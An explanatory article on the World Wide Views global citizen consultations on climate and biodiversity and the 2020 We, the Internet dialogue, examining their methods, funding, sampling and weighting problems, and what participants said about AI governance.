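# World Wide Views and We, the Internet: global citizen deliberation on climate, biodiversity and artificial intelligence

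## Where World Wide Views came from and how a meeting day works

World Wide Views is a method for finding out what ordinary people in many countries think about a question their governments are negotiating. Groups of about 100 people meet in their own countries on the same day. They get the same information, discuss the same questions at small tables and vote individually. The organisers then publish the votes and take them to the negotiators. The three editions covered global warming in 2009, biodiversity in 2012, and climate and energy in 2015, and each was tied to a United Nations conference. In 2020 Missions Publiques, a French citizen-participation organisation that had helped to run the third edition, held a related dialogue on the future of the internet, including artificial intelligence.

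The method comes from the Danish Board of Technology, which Denmark set up in 1986 to assess new technologies and advise its parliament on them. The Board became known for the consensus conference, in which a small panel of lay people spends several days working out a joint position on a technical question. Lars Klüver, who was president of the first World Wide Views, adapted the format from a procedure American scientists used among themselves, according to newDemocracy's *Episode 4* (2020).

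The Danish Board of Technology went global to address what it called a "democratic gap". In *World Wide Views on Global Warming* (2009), the policy report on the first edition, the Board argued that as markets, technologies and environmental problems become global, so does policymaking, and the people who decide move further away from the people who live with the decisions. Scientists, politicians and interest groups had the climate debate largely to themselves. On *WWViews*, a web page about the method, the Board added that many countries have some tradition of involving citizens in decisions, but no such tradition exists at the global level.

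The Board gave two reasons for closing the gap. It is fair to consult people who will have to pay for new technology, change what they buy and perhaps rebuild their houses, and people are more likely to accept policies that require these changes if someone has listened to them first. A decent cross-section of citizens is enough for fairness but not for acceptance, because the few thousand who attend cannot consent on behalf of the billions who do not. At best, they can indicate what others would accept if they knew as much as the participants.

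### Seven requirements

The Board settled the design in early 2008, at a workshop with the first organisations that had agreed to run meetings. The requirements, and the features that answer them, were these:

- Cheap and easy. Any country should be able to take part, whatever its income or general level of education, so the meeting lasts one day and local organisers get a ready-made set of materials to translate.
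- A clear link to policymaking. The questions came from the agenda of the coming climate talks.
- Both global and national. Each country's votes stand alone as a national result, which the local organiser can take to its own government, and they also count towards a world result.
- Clear and comparable results. Every country used identical questions, fixed answer options and the same schedule, and a shared website put the results side by side.
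- Informed citizens. Participants got a booklet beforehand and saw a short video before each discussion.
- Deliberation. They talked at moderated tables before anyone voted.
- Qualitative and quantitative results. Besides voting on fixed questions, participants wrote recommendations in their own words.

Da Silva's 2015 master's thesis, *Public Participation in Global Environmental Governance*, drew on interviews with the Board's staff and local organisers. It put the cost of one meeting at between 30,000 and 100,000 euros, depending on the country's size and prices. At those rates, the 44 meetings held in 2009 would have cost about 1.3 to 4.4 million euros in total, before any central costs.

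The requirements also conflict. Comparing countries needs fixed answers, which limit people to options someone else thought of in advance. The Board knew this and added the written recommendations to compensate.

### Preparing the 2009 meetings

The idea dates from late 2007. COP15, the fifteenth conference of the parties to the UN climate convention, was due in Copenhagen in December 2009, and expectations of a new global deal were growing. From 2008 until May 2009 the Board looked for national partners, the organisations that would recruit participants and run the meeting in each country. A partner should preferably have some experience with citizen participation, be unbiased about climate change, and be able to follow the common guidelines and cover its own costs.

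According to World Wide Views' *FAQ*, the organisers also ruled out organisations with a vested interest in climate change, universities that only wanted to do research, and consultancies that could not work without profit. They wanted partners who would be "active advocates" for the political relevance of the results. This conflicts a little with neutrality, because an organisation that campaigns for the votes to count has a stake in the votes looking clear and important, even if it has no position on climate policy.

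More than 50 partners, including public councils, parliamentary technology offices, civil society groups and universities, ran 44 meetings in 38 countries. The Board paid for the central management, the method, the questions and the information material. Most partners raised their own funds, while the Danish and Norwegian foreign ministries sponsored several partners from developing countries. Other organisations wanted to join but could not raise the funds, so which countries took part depended partly on funding.

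Work on the questions began in mid-2008. The Board and its partners chose 12, all directly relevant to the COP15 negotiations, and grouped them into four themes: climate change and its consequences, the long-term goal and its urgency, greenhouse gas emissions, and the economics of technology and adaptation. A 40-page booklet gave the background, drawing on the fourth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science. Da Silva notes that the Board hired a journalist to write the booklet to guard against bias. Four videos of 5 to 12 minutes repeated the essentials. A scientific advisory board checked the material, and focus groups in different parts of the world tested it before it was final.

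The second edition provides better evidence of how much such a trial run can change. *国際的政策決定プロセスへの市民コンサルテーションの試み* (池辺, 寺村 and colleagues, 2014), a report by Miraikan, the Tokyo science museum that hosted the Japanese meeting in 2012, describes a half-day trial with ten people. The museum then told the Board that the draft booklet treated biodiversity as something that mainly benefits people in developing countries, and that the questions had little to do with daily life. Partners in Calgary and Zambia complained that some questions led people towards one answer. The Board corrected the booklet's treatment of who benefits from biodiversity and removed a photograph that Miraikan thought slanted. It left the questions almost unchanged, arguing that the answers had to be useful to negotiators. Focus groups could therefore get factual errors corrected, but the organisers still set the agenda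 to suit the UN conference.

From 23 to 25 March 2009, most of the national project managers attended a training seminar in Copenhagen so that everyone would run the meeting the same way. The Board trained latecomers individually.

Recruitment followed between May and August. Participants in each country were meant to reflect its population in age, gender, occupation, education and whether they lived in town or countryside. Partners could add criteria that mattered locally, such as ethnic group. Climate experts, whether scientists or people with a stake in the issue, could not take part. Several countries fell short of these targets.

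The rules set the make-up of the group but let each partner decide how to recruit it. Hennen and Knapp (2009), in *World Wide Views on Global Warming*, report that the German partner, a technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe, drew its panel at random from the population registers. For the 2012 meeting, Miraikan hired a market research firm, which picked people from its own pool of online survey-takers and offered them 12,000 yen for the day. Both methods can produce the right proportions of young and old or town and country, but a register also includes people who would never sign up to answer surveys, although they can still decline the invitation.

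### The day itself

On 26 September 2009, the first meeting opened at nine in the morning in Australia, and the last closed 36 hours later in California. Participants sat at tables of five to eight, each with a trained moderator, while a head facilitator led the whole meeting. At most meetings, a minister, a negotiator or another official opened or closed the day.

Four thematic sessions took up most of the day. Each began with a short introduction from the facilitator and a video on the theme, which participants then discussed at their tables. The moderators had to make sure everyone could speak and hear other opinions. They kept their own views to themselves, and the Board's rules also barred them from supplying information beyond the common material, as 池辺 and colleagues explain. This keeps a well-read moderator in one country from skewing the results, but it also leaves participants with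 no one to ask about facts the booklet does not cover.

Participants did not have to reach agreement. At the end of the session, each participant voted anonymously on two to four questions by choosing among fixed answers. The group at each table counted the votes first, then the staff counted them and sent the totals straight to the website. A session took between 30 and 90 minutes, according to *World Wide Views*, a description of the method by the British charity Involve.

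One question from the 2012 edition, for example, asked which should have priority when a new nature reserve gets in the way of existing local economic activity. Participants could choose the reserve, the reserve unless very important economic activity was at stake, the economic interest unless the natural area was very important, the economic interest outright, or "don't know". No option let them ask who owned the land or whether farming and conservation could share it.

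In 2009 the day ended with a fifth session, in which each table wrote one recommendation to the COP15 negotiators in its own words. Everyone at each meeting then voted on the recommendations from all its tables, and the staff posted the resulting ranked list too.

Anyone could follow the results online as they came in and compare them by country, continent or income group. Some meetings linked up by video, and some organisers showed their participants results from other countries. This made the event feel global, which was one of its aims. But if participants saw those results before voting, their votes were not fully independent of the earlier ones.

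### How it differs from a poll and from a citizens' assembly

The organisers say that opinion polls collect "reflex" answers, while World Wide Views aims for "reflected" ones, given after a day of information and discussion. This lets them ask more detailed questions than would make sense in a telephone survey. The Board also called the results a leading indicator of what ordinary polls would find later, as populations learned more about climate change. This forecast assumes that the public will learn roughly what the booklet taught, but most people don't form their views on climate policy that way.

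Polls usually have larger samples, and so smaller margins of error. With a truly random sample of 100, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way; with 1,000 people it is about three. The Board conceded that its sample size limited the statistical validity of the national results, and claimed only that the groups were large and diverse enough to show general trends. World Wide Views' *Further information on the results* explains that the 2012 world percentages give every country's result equal weight, whatever its population or the number of people who attended, so Saint Lucia counted as much as China. This is closer to the one-country-one-vote practice of UN bodies than to a survey of the world's population.

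Da Silva considers the deliberative poll the closest relative of World Wide Views. In this method, developed by the American political scientist James Fishkin, a sample of people answer a questionnaire, learn about and discuss the subject, and then answer again. World Wide Views participants do not vote on arrival, so the results show what they thought at the end of the day but cannot by themselves show how the discussion affected their opinions.

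In a citizens' assembly, by contrast, a single group meets for several days or weekends, questions experts with differing views and drafts joint recommendations. The group has time to decide that it was asked the wrong question. World Wide Views gives up that opportunity in exchange for breadth. Its participants also never meet people from other countries face to face. Earlier European exercises had tried that. In Meeting of Minds, a project on brain science in which the Board took part, participants met first in national groups and then in person with people from other countries, in several languages. Interpreters are expensive even for a European meeting, so separate national meetings were the practical choice for 38 countries.

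The Board also considered holding the consultation online but decided against it. It argued that discussion works better face to face, and that unequal access and the reliance on writing would distort who took part. It also doubted that online consultation would work everywhere, and expected a physical event to attract more attention.

### What changed in 2012 and 2015

The table compares the three editions with the 2020 dialogue. The dialogue's organisers took the results to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting that discusses internet policy but makes no binding decisions.

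| Topic | Date | Countries | Participants | Fixed questions | Target UN meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 26 September 2009 | 38 | about 4,000 | 12 | COP15 (climate), Copenhagen |
| Biodiversity | 15 September 2012 | 25 | about 3,000 | 13 | COP11 (biodiversity), Hyderabad |
| Climate and energy | 6 June 2015 | 76 | about 10,000 | 34 | COP21 (climate), Paris |
| Future of the internet | October 2020 | more than 70 | about 5,500 | – | Internet Governance Forum |

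Some of these figures are uncertain. For 2020, Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects, lists more than 70 countries, while Missions Publiques gives 77 in *We will be at IGF 2020 to present the Global Citizens’ Dialogue’s results* (2020) and more than 80 in *We, the Internet*. The 2015 total looks high, because the Danish Board of Technology's results report on that edition, *World Wide Views on Climate and Energy* (2015), lists 97 meetings with an average of 89 people each, or about 8,600 people in all.

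In 2009 the Board had invented the exercise before seeking an audience for it, but the second edition involved its intended audience from the start. The Danish environment ministry initiated it, and the secretariat of the UN biodiversity convention joined the ministry and the Board on a steering group that met about once a month, according to World Wide Views' *What is WWViews on Biodiversity?*. The ministry and the VILLUM Foundation, a Danish private foundation, paid for the coordination, and the Japan Biodiversity Fund sponsored partners from developing countries. Denmark abolished the Board as a public body in June 2012, less than three months before the meetings, and it continued as a private foundation. It has been called Democracy X since 2024, according to EPTA's *Denmark*.

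The 2012 edition also dropped the common recommendation session and left partners free to hold a fifth session of their own. Miraikan did so, asking each participant to write down the most important thing about biodiversity and why. It offered the idea to the other partners, but only South Africa showed interest. By 2015 the Board had cut "qualitative and quantitative" from its published list of design requirements, leaving six. Some countries still let people write recommendations to their own governments, but the results sent to the UN from every country were percentages.

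The third edition was much bigger, mainly because of the French state. The UN climate secretariat, the Board, Missions Publiques and France's National Commission for Public Debate initiated it together, with backing from the French government as host of COP21. The French ecology ministry gave financial support to 61 countries, and the foreign ministry had its embassies help choose local organisers. Training also expanded, with two seminars in Paris, one each in Guadeloupe and La Réunion, and eight more online. A new recruitment rule required partners to check, where statistics existed, that members of environmental organisations were not over-represented.

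French funding removed the obstacle that had kept poorer partners out in 2009, but it also made the consultation depend heavily on a government that badly wanted the Paris talks to succeed. ENGIE, a large French gas and electricity company, was also a sponsor. The original rule against vested interests had only ever applied to the partners who ran the meetings, not to sponsors.

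## What the climate and biodiversity votes found, and how far countries can be compared

In all three editions, large majorities wanted governments to do more about the environment than they were doing. The Danish Board of Technology reported that in 2009, 91 per cent of participants thought a deal at COP15 was urgent, 7 per cent thought it could wait and 1 per cent wanted none. Most participants (88 per cent) thought the world should accept no more than 2 degrees Celsius of warming above pre-industrial levels, and half wanted to hold the temperature where it was or bring it back down. On emissions, 89 per cent wanted the Annex 1 countries, the industrialised states listed in the UN climate convention, to make cuts of 25–40 per cent or more by 2020. Participants also asked more of poorer countries than the negotiators did. Fully 76 per cent wanted fast-growing economies such as China and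 India to cut their emissions outright, which was not under negotiation at the talks.

In 36 of the 38 countries, at least 80 per cent of participants called a deal urgent, but only 67 per cent did in Russia and 51 per cent in China. The Chinese figure is low partly because 29 per cent of the group had no opinion or did not want to answer. Among those who gave an opinion, 72 per cent called a deal urgent.

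In 2012, three in four participants were "very concerned" about the loss of biodiversity, and over 90 per cent wanted a legal framework for more protected areas in international waters, according to World Wide Views' *The Project*. Opinions were more divided when someone would have to pay. *Technology Assessment and Public Participation*, the American organisers' report on the 2012 edition (Worthington, Cavalier and colleagues, 2012), describes a vote on whether the Nagoya Protocol should also apply to species collected before it took effect. Under the protocol, companies that use plants, animals or microbes from another country share the benefits with that country. In developing countries 87 per cent said yes, compared with 61 per cent in developed countries, where most of the companies are.

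The Danish Board of Technology found that in 2015, 78 per cent of participants were very concerned about climate change and 63 per cent wanted the Paris conference to do "whatever it takes" to keep warming below 2 degrees. Ninety-seven per cent wanted a goal of zero emissions by the end of the century, and 68 per cent wanted it to be legally binding on all countries. Fewer supported the steps that zero emissions would require. Forty-five per cent wanted to stop exploring for all fossil fuels, 17 per cent wanted to stop exploring only for coal, and 23 per cent wanted exploration to continue.

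The Board concluded that concern had grown since 2009, when 62 per cent of participants were very concerned. But the mix of countries had also changed. Eighteen of the 38 countries in 2009 were industrialised, compared with 14 of the 76 in 2015, and participants in developing countries were about ten points more concerned. The change in mix alone would explain roughly three points of the 16-point rise. Comparing only the countries that took part in both years would be a better test.

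### Sampling error and recruitment

For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p say yes, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 people split evenly, that is 9.8 points either way. A comparison between two countries includes the error of both samples, so its margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), or about 14 points. If half of one group and 60 per cent of another vote yes, chance could easily explain the difference. The 2009 gap between Russia, at 67 per cent, and China, at 51 per cent, was 16 points, just above that margin.

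The average group in 2015 may have been nearer 97 people than 89, because the report's annex counts 9,378 participants, but some groups were much smaller than 100. Kuwait's percentages on fossil fuel exploration were 47.83, 34.78, 17.39 and zero, which exactly match 11, 8, 4 and 0 votes out of 23, so apparently only 23 people voted. The margin of error for a group that size is about 20 percentage points. The report nevertheless lists Kuwait among the resource-rich countries where stopping all exploration was the most popular option.

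China is also on this list but shouldn't be. The most common response there was "don't know" or no answer, at 35 per cent, while 27 per cent wanted to stop all exploration and 26 per cent wanted to stop it for coal only, a difference of one vote in a group of about 100. As in 2009, a Chinese group was unusually reluctant to take a position, and the votes can't show whether the participants were undecided or just cautious.

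Even these margins understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that the organisers drew people at random and that everyone they drew turned up. Most partners instead filled demographic quotas, which do not control for how much people care about the subject. Someone who spends a Saturday discussing biodiversity probably cares more about it than a neighbour of the same age and occupation who doesn't. Recruiting more people in the same way would shrink the margin of error without reducing this bias.

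Participants in the American meetings of 2012 were well to the left of the public. Worthington and colleagues found that 64 per cent placed themselves left of centre and 11 per cent right of centre. In a national survey the same year, 21 per cent of Americans called themselves liberal and 40 per cent conservative. The scales differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Members of environmental organisations were also over-represented, even though the application form asked about membership so that organisers could limit their number.

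In the United States, 85 per cent of participants were very concerned about biodiversity loss, against 58 per cent in the other developed countries. (The report's summary gives 63 per cent for the United States, but its text and table both give 85.) The 27-point difference is far outside the sampling margin, but it could come entirely from who agreed to attend in Boston, Denver, Phoenix and Washington.

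Worthington and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that the majorities are so large and so consistent across countries that a more balanced group would still have produced majorities. Their size is a good argument for some votes. Suppose half of every group came because they already wanted action, and all of them voted for it. A result of 91 per cent would then mean that 82 per cent of the other half also voted for it, but a result of 63 per cent, like the vote for "whatever it takes", would mean that only 26 per cent did. The consistency is less persuasive, because a bias that all the meetings share would also make their results agree.

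### Departures that the organisers admit

The Board's 2009 report says that many countries had too few participants from the least educated group, that a few countries had well under 100 participants, and that some partners recruited from a small area to save money.

In the American meetings of 2012, 4 per cent of participants had not finished high school, compared with 14 per cent of the population, while 59 per cent had a university degree, compared with 28 per cent. The less educated may also have had less influence at the tables. An observer at one table noted that two women stopped listening while a man talked about capital, efficiency and regulation. In exit surveys from Phoenix and Washington, participants with a high school education or less were the most likely to say that essential ideas from the discussions were missing from the results. They were also somewhat less satisfied with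 the day, though still satisfied on the whole. This evidence comes from one table and two cities, but it suggests that recruiting participants in proportion to the population would not be enough to give the less educated an equal say.

Recruiting participants locally can change what a country's result means. In 2015, the United Kingdom's result came entirely from Scotland. In 2012, France held two meetings, one in Nord-Pas-de-Calais and one in La Réunion, an island in the Indian Ocean. The meetings had equal weight, so half of the French result came from La Réunion.

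### How the world percentages were calculated

The 2015 report gives each country equal weight, and each meeting within a country equal weight, as World Wide Views did in 2012.

The Maldives and China held one meeting each in 2012. If 90 out of 100 people in the Maldives and 50 out of 100 in China said yes to a question, the average of the two countries would be 70 per cent. If each result were weighted by population, about 0.4 million for the Maldives and 1.35 billion for China, the average would be 50.01 per cent. The equal-weight rule therefore gives each resident of the Maldives more than 3,000 times the weight of a resident of China. India held four meetings that year but had no more weight than the Maldives.

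This can change the headline results substantially. The 2009 report does not explain how the Board calculated its world figures, but China had more than a quarter of the combined population of the 38 countries. If the other countries averaged a little over 90 per cent on urgency, weighting by population would lower the 91 per cent to about 80, which is still a large majority.

The equal-weight figure is an average of countries, but the 2015 report presents it as what "citizens worldwide" want.

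### The carbon tax question

The day after the 2015 meetings, AFP (2015), in *Global citizens 'very concerned' about climate*, reported that less than half of the participants supported a carbon tax. Shankleman, in *Poll*, an article on the BusinessGreen website, reported that 90 per cent of the world did. They were writing about the same question. The answers, in AFP's early figures, were:

| Answer | Share |
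|---|---|
| A carbon tax for all countries | 16% |
| A carbon tax for all countries, with rising costs for those that do not reduce emissions | 42% |
| A carbon tax linked to a country's level of development | 30% |
| No carbon tax | nearly 10% |

The first three add up to 88 per cent, which is also the figure in the Board's final report. AFP seems to have mistaken the 42 per cent who chose the most popular version of the tax for its total support, but people who chose another version were not voting against a tax. The 90 per cent headline is closer, but it overstates enthusiasm for the policy, because participants with mild doubts had three options in favour of a tax and only one against.

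Another question from the same day asked participants to pick two approaches for making large cuts in emissions. Subsidies for renewable energy got 56 per cent, support for low-carbon technology 46 per cent and carbon pricing only 21 per cent. Although most participants would accept some form of carbon tax, about four in five left carbon pricing out of their top two. The Board's report gives both figures, but under the heading "Introduce carbon taxes and invest in renewable energy".

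The 2012 question about nature reserves and economic interests has the same difficulty. Worldwide, 31 per cent put the reserve first, and another 46 per cent did so unless very important economic aims were at stake. The British Ecological Society's *Citizens across the globe call for greater protection of biodiversity* combined the two groups to report that about 75 per cent favoured new protected areas, and then mentioned the condition. The figure would mislead without the condition, because a government could agree with the 46 per cent and still approve a mine whenever it considered the mine important enough.

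### Do people want tougher policies as they learn more?

The Board's 2009 report claimed the votes indicate that the more people learn about climate change, "the tougher they want climate change policies to be". The votes can't show that, because participants did not vote on arrival, and the report describes no earlier survey and no control group of similar people who did not take part.

In 2015, researchers gathered better evidence by surveying participants before and after the event at 18 of the 97 meetings. *The Impact of Public Deliberation on Climate Change Opinions Among U.S. Citizens* (Ghimire, Anbar and Chhetri, 2021) analysed 195 responses from the four American meetings. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 1 to 7, about a month before the meeting and again right after it.

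Average agreement rose significantly on five statements. Participants were more likely to say that climate change already affected their daily lives and would reduce their children's quality of life. They also had more faith in international agreements, new technologies, and experts and science. Participants on the right or in the centre changed their views significantly on four statements, and those on the left on two. But the study combines right and centre in one group, and only 15 per cent of participants were on the right, so it provides little evidence about conservatives alone.

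This only partly supports the Board's claim. More concern and more faith in agreements might well go with wanting tougher policies, but believing that technology will solve the problem could just as easily make people want milder ones. The closest test of the claim was a statement that people must accept significantly lower income and comfort to avoid serious climate problems, and agreement with it did not change significantly.

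This study also had no control group, as Ghimire and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the meeting probably caused the change because no major political or weather event happened between the two surveys. That is plausible, but participants who had just spent a day with the organisers may also have given answers they thought the organisers would like. The researchers credit the table discussions in particular, but participants also received a 32-page booklet and watched five videos between the surveys, and the study cannot separate the effects of these from those of the discussions.

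The Board also claimed that the votes were a leading indicator of later polls. To test this, researchers would need to put the same questions to random samples in later years. Ghimire and colleagues cite a poll published by the Pew Research Center in 2019, in which 59 per cent of Americans were concerned about climate change, ranking the United States 20th out of 26 countries. Ten years earlier, 90 per cent of American participants had called a climate deal urgent. The two questions differ, so the poll doesn't refute the Board's claim, but it gives little sign that the public had moved towards the participants' view.

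### Fixed questions and a single global voice

Some scholars doubt that consultations like this can measure opinion without shaping it. Ghimire and colleagues discuss research on framing effects, in which the wording of questions and background material influences the answers. They reply that the Board had years of experience and prepared its 2015 questions and background material carefully.

The written recommendations of 2009 included ideas that the fixed questions missed. About a third called for new international institutions, and the Board noted that participants often proposed ones that neither the booklet nor the questions mentioned. Many also asked for cheap or free clean technology for poor countries. The Board says they raised this "without prompting", which slightly overstates it, since one of the day's four themes was the economics of technology and adaptation.

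According to Worthington and colleagues, the Board dropped this session from the common programme in 2012 because it had found the recommendations hard to combine with the votes when presenting them at COP15. It did not want to ask people for views it could not analyse in the few weeks before the conference. That is a fair practical reason, but the format lost its main check on its own questions.

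The American organisers kept their own written session. Participants at one table in Denver opposed signing the biodiversity treaty because they thought the country could not afford an expensive new programme, but they wanted schools to teach biodiversity and the government to fund research on it. That combination of views would be hard to guess from percentages.

A deeper objection concerns the idea of a global public. Ghimire and colleagues cite Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics. She compared biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union and found that each had its own settled way of reasoning about risk. They also quote the geographer Mike Hulme, who says a single future "imagined by a collective 'we' is an unachievable goal". If that is right, identical percentages in two countries may reflect different opinions. People in one place might vote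 for a binding treaty because they trust the UN, and people in another because they distrust their national government.

The organisers' best reply is that the answers were similar. In 2015, developed and developing countries differed by an average of only 4.2 points, and the Board announced that "the 'North-South' gap is closing". The report gives no earlier figure, so it can't show that the gap is closing. The average may also overstate the agreement, because if it includes every answer option, those that hardly anyone chose anywhere will lower it.

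The largest differences were often on subjects that the negotiators were arguing about:

| Answer in 2015 | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| High-income countries should pay more than already agreed after 2020 | 68% | 81% |
| Developing countries' efforts should depend entirely on funding from developed countries | 10% | 22% |
| All developing countries should be treated the same way | 9% | 21% |
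| Any country should have the right to inspect others | 61% | 48% |
| Only donor countries should be allowed to inspect, and only the countries they fund | 16% | 31% |

These averages cover many countries, so sampling error matters less than it does in a comparison of two countries, although differences in recruitment could still affect the results. People in rich and poor countries agreed that climate change was serious and that governments should act, but they agreed less about who should pay for that action and who should check it.

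## What We, the Internet asked about artificial intelligence in 2020

Missions Publiques launched We, the Internet at the 2017 Internet Governance Forum in Geneva, two years after it helped to run the third World Wide Views. It kept most of that format, but the subject was less familiar than climate and energy. Some of the 2020 participants had never come across artificial intelligence as a topic.

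The organisers first tested the approach in 17 dialogues in 2018 and 2019 (Internet Governance Forum, *Internet governance with and for the citizens*, 2020). Five of these took place in 2019, in Brazil, Rwanda, Germany, Japan and Bangladesh, according to the Fijian organisers' report, *The Global Citizens' Dialogue on the Future of the Internet (Fiji)* (Prasad, Nisha and colleagues, 2020). Missions Publiques presented the first results at the 2019 Internet Governance Forum in Berlin. For 2020 it planned face-to-face meetings with more than 10,000 people in over 100 countries, all on 6 June.

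### Who paid, and who chose the topics

The project's backers sat on its advisory board. Participedia lists Google, Facebook, UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture), the German foreign office and the Council of Europe among them. The Internet Society, the World Economic Forum and the Wikimedia Foundation were also members. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications supported the project from the beginning.

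The board provided money and help in kind. In the organisers' words, it also "identifies the key topics" and "agrees on the core controversies to deal with". McCarthy, Mahony and colleagues write in *The Pragmatic School of Thought in Open Science* that the same partners made up the scientific committee. Two of the paper's authors were Missions Publiques employees.

This raises a question of independence, because Google and Facebook helped decide what the public would discuss about their own business. Both companies make money from personal data, run platforms on which disinformation spreads, and develop AI, and the dialogue's three main subjects were data, disinformation and AI. World Wide Views had taken sponsorship from the energy company ENGIE in 2015, but We, the Internet gave its sponsors a formal role in setting the agenda.

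Governments and UN bodies also had interests of their own. Simon Kreye of the German foreign office said his ministry had joined specifically to learn what citizens thought about disinformation, according to a transcript of the Internet Governance Forum session *Internet Governance with and for the Citizens* (2020). UNESCO's policy recommendations became the main material for the group work on AI.

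There is no sign that the sponsors softened the results. Missions Publiques published the finding that participants rated the private sector last when asked who should have a part in decisions about the internet. Influence over the questions is harder to detect. One of the AI questions was whether organisations should have to hire ethicists, which would cost a large technology company very little. None of the AI questions in the Fijian results covered whether companies should pay for harm their systems cause, or need permission before releasing them. The organisers may have run out of time for such questions, but with AI developers on the board, outsiders can't rule out influence over which questions were chosen.

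### What Covid changed

The pandemic made a single day of meetings impossible, so Missions Publiques postponed the citizens' dialogue to October and accepted online and mixed formats. Antoine Vergne, who coordinated the project, told the Internet Governance Forum in 2021 that about half of the dialogues took place online (*Internet governance with and for the citizens*, 2021).

Fiji held its dialogue in person on 3 October. Portugal held its dialogue on Zoom on 7, 8 and 10 October, with 86 people in two groups, according to ICS-ULisboa's *Global Citizens' Dialogue on the Future of Internet*. The American partner, the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO) at Arizona State University, ran two four-hour online sessions on 24 and 25 October. Missions Publiques presented preliminary results in early November, while some countries were still preparing their dialogues, so participants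 in those countries could have seen other countries' answers before giving their own.

Some Brazilians had to travel by boat to reach a place with an internet connection, even though their meeting was online. In Benin, where the meeting was in person, some people travelled for three hours, Missions Publiques (2020) reported.

The mix of formats also makes countries harder to compare. If Fiji and Portugal gave different answers, the cause might be national opinion, or it might be that one group met in person for a day and the other met over several Zoom sessions.

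Published country counts differ mainly because they cover different things. Just over 70 countries seem to have held a citizens' dialogue. CSPO's American briefing slides, *Global Citizens' Dialogue on the future of Internet*, list 77, but CSPO prepared them before all the meetings had taken place, and at least one partner outside the United States cancelled at the last minute. Vergne explained in another session, the Internet Governance Forum's *Internet governance with and for the Citizens* (2021), that the figure of about 80 covers both the citizens' dialogue and a separate dialogue for people who work on internet policy. The policy dialogue, held online in June 2020, drew people from more than 80 countries by itself. Vergne has also used the figure of 80 for the citizens' dialogue alone, which is probably too high.

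### Who took part

About 5,500 people took part, a little over half the goal. Missions Publiques counts 5,708 unique respondents, but its quantitative data include only between 3,513 and 4,503 answers. If those are the numbers for individual questions, between 21 and 38 per cent of respondents are missing from each result. People who find a question difficult are probably more likely to skip it, which matters for a subject like AI.

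Most participants were young. By Participedia's figures, 39 per cent were under 25, 26.5 per cent were 25 to 34, and at most about 11 per cent were 55 or over. Students and school pupils made up 38 per cent. Vergne defended the large share of young people by comparing it with the world's population, about four in ten of whom are under 25. But most of those are children. Among people aged 15 and over, only about one in five is under 25, so the dialogue had roughly twice as many young people as a representative group would have had.

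Women made up 51.9 per cent of participants and men 46.6 per cent. A quarter of participants came from Latin America and the Caribbean and 23.4 per cent from Africa, but only 19.4 per cent came from Asia and the Pacific, where more than half of the world's people live. Educated people were over-represented, and most multilingual countries held the event only in their dominant language.

Partners chose their own recruitment methods, subject to approval by Missions Publiques. Some mailed invitations to randomly selected people, some used social media and some sent recruiters into the street. CSPO put out an open call for applicants aged 18 or over, which probably attracted people who already wanted to talk about the internet.

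### The AI session, step by step

Participants could prepare with a 42-page briefing or, if they found it too long, rely on a summary on the day. *Balanced Information Briefing* (Horejsova, Borg Psaila and colleagues, 2020) says the AI session was meant to understand people's hopes and fears about AI and their priorities at international level.

The American version of the session lasted 90 minutes. After a video, the facilitator went through some everyday uses of AI: speech recognition, personalised content, email filters, screening of job applicants and clinical diagnosis. The slides defined AI as "a technique that enables computational systems to mimic any type of intelligence", and machine learning as the type of AI in which an algorithm develops its own rules from data. According to the slides, most current talk about AI was really about machine learning.

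A machine-learning system goes through two phases, training and deployment. In training, people or computers collect data, and someone selects and prepares the relevant part. A learning algorithm then looks for statistical patterns in that part and produces a new algorithm, called the model. In deployment, the model uses those patterns to make a prediction from new data.

The slides listed five stages where this can go wrong, which applicant screening can illustrate. A company might start with inaccurate records of its past hiring (data collection) or filter out records that matter (preparation). It might choose bad settings for the algorithm (training), use a model built for office jobs to select nurses (deployment), or treat a rough score as a final judgement (interpretation). The slides also warned that if a minority hardly appears in the training data, the model will learn that bias and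 may discriminate. Complex models are hard to understand, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for their decisions, and people who use them may lose some autonomy.

The groups then worked on 11 policy areas taken from UNESCO's recommendations:

| Policy area | Main proposals on the slides |
|---|---|
| Diversity and inclusiveness | Prevent discrimination; respect cultural differences |
| Labour market | Retrain people of all ages; give affected workers a fair transition |
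| Social and economic impact | Prevent monopolies; assess AI's effects on society |
| Culture and environment | Preserve culture; study effects on language; reduce environmental harm |
| Ethics education | Teach AI ethics in schools and universities |
| Ethics research | Fund research; give scientists easier access to data |
| Ethical use in development | Share infrastructure, money and expertise between countries |
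| International cooperation | Research AI ethics through international organisations |
| Governance mechanisms | Include diverse people; allow outside audits; consider an international legal framework |
| Trustworthiness | Set requirements and standards for transparency |
| Responsibility and privacy | Establish who is responsible; punish harm; let people delete their data |

A group that spent the whole 90 minutes on the policy areas would have had only about eight minutes for each. The video and the introduction to machine learning took up part of the session, so the actual time was shorter.

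Most of the proposals, such as preventing discrimination or teaching ethics, are also hard to oppose. Difficulties arise when aims conflict, which the slides did little to show. The last area, for instance, paired stronger privacy with a "commons" approach to data, which would make it easier for different organisations to combine and use data sets. These two aims can conflict, and a participant who supported the whole package would not have told policymakers which to put first.

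The slides did not mention weapons, state surveillance or AI systems that act for long periods without supervision, and they included no proposal to ban any use of AI. They also described AI as able to solve only very well defined problems. That was reasonable for most AI products in 2020, but it is no longer true. Current models take open-ended instructions in ordinary language, write and test software, and solve research problems that their users could not have spelled out step by step. The votes are therefore evidence of what people thought about email filters and applicant screening, but a poor guide to what they would think about today's AI.

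### What participants said about AI

Missions Publiques' *What citizens think about the Internet and its future* reported that 72 per cent of participants wanted AI dealt with at the global level, compared with 66 per cent for internet governance and 64 per cent for internet access. Participants preferred to leave data and disinformation to regional and national bodies.

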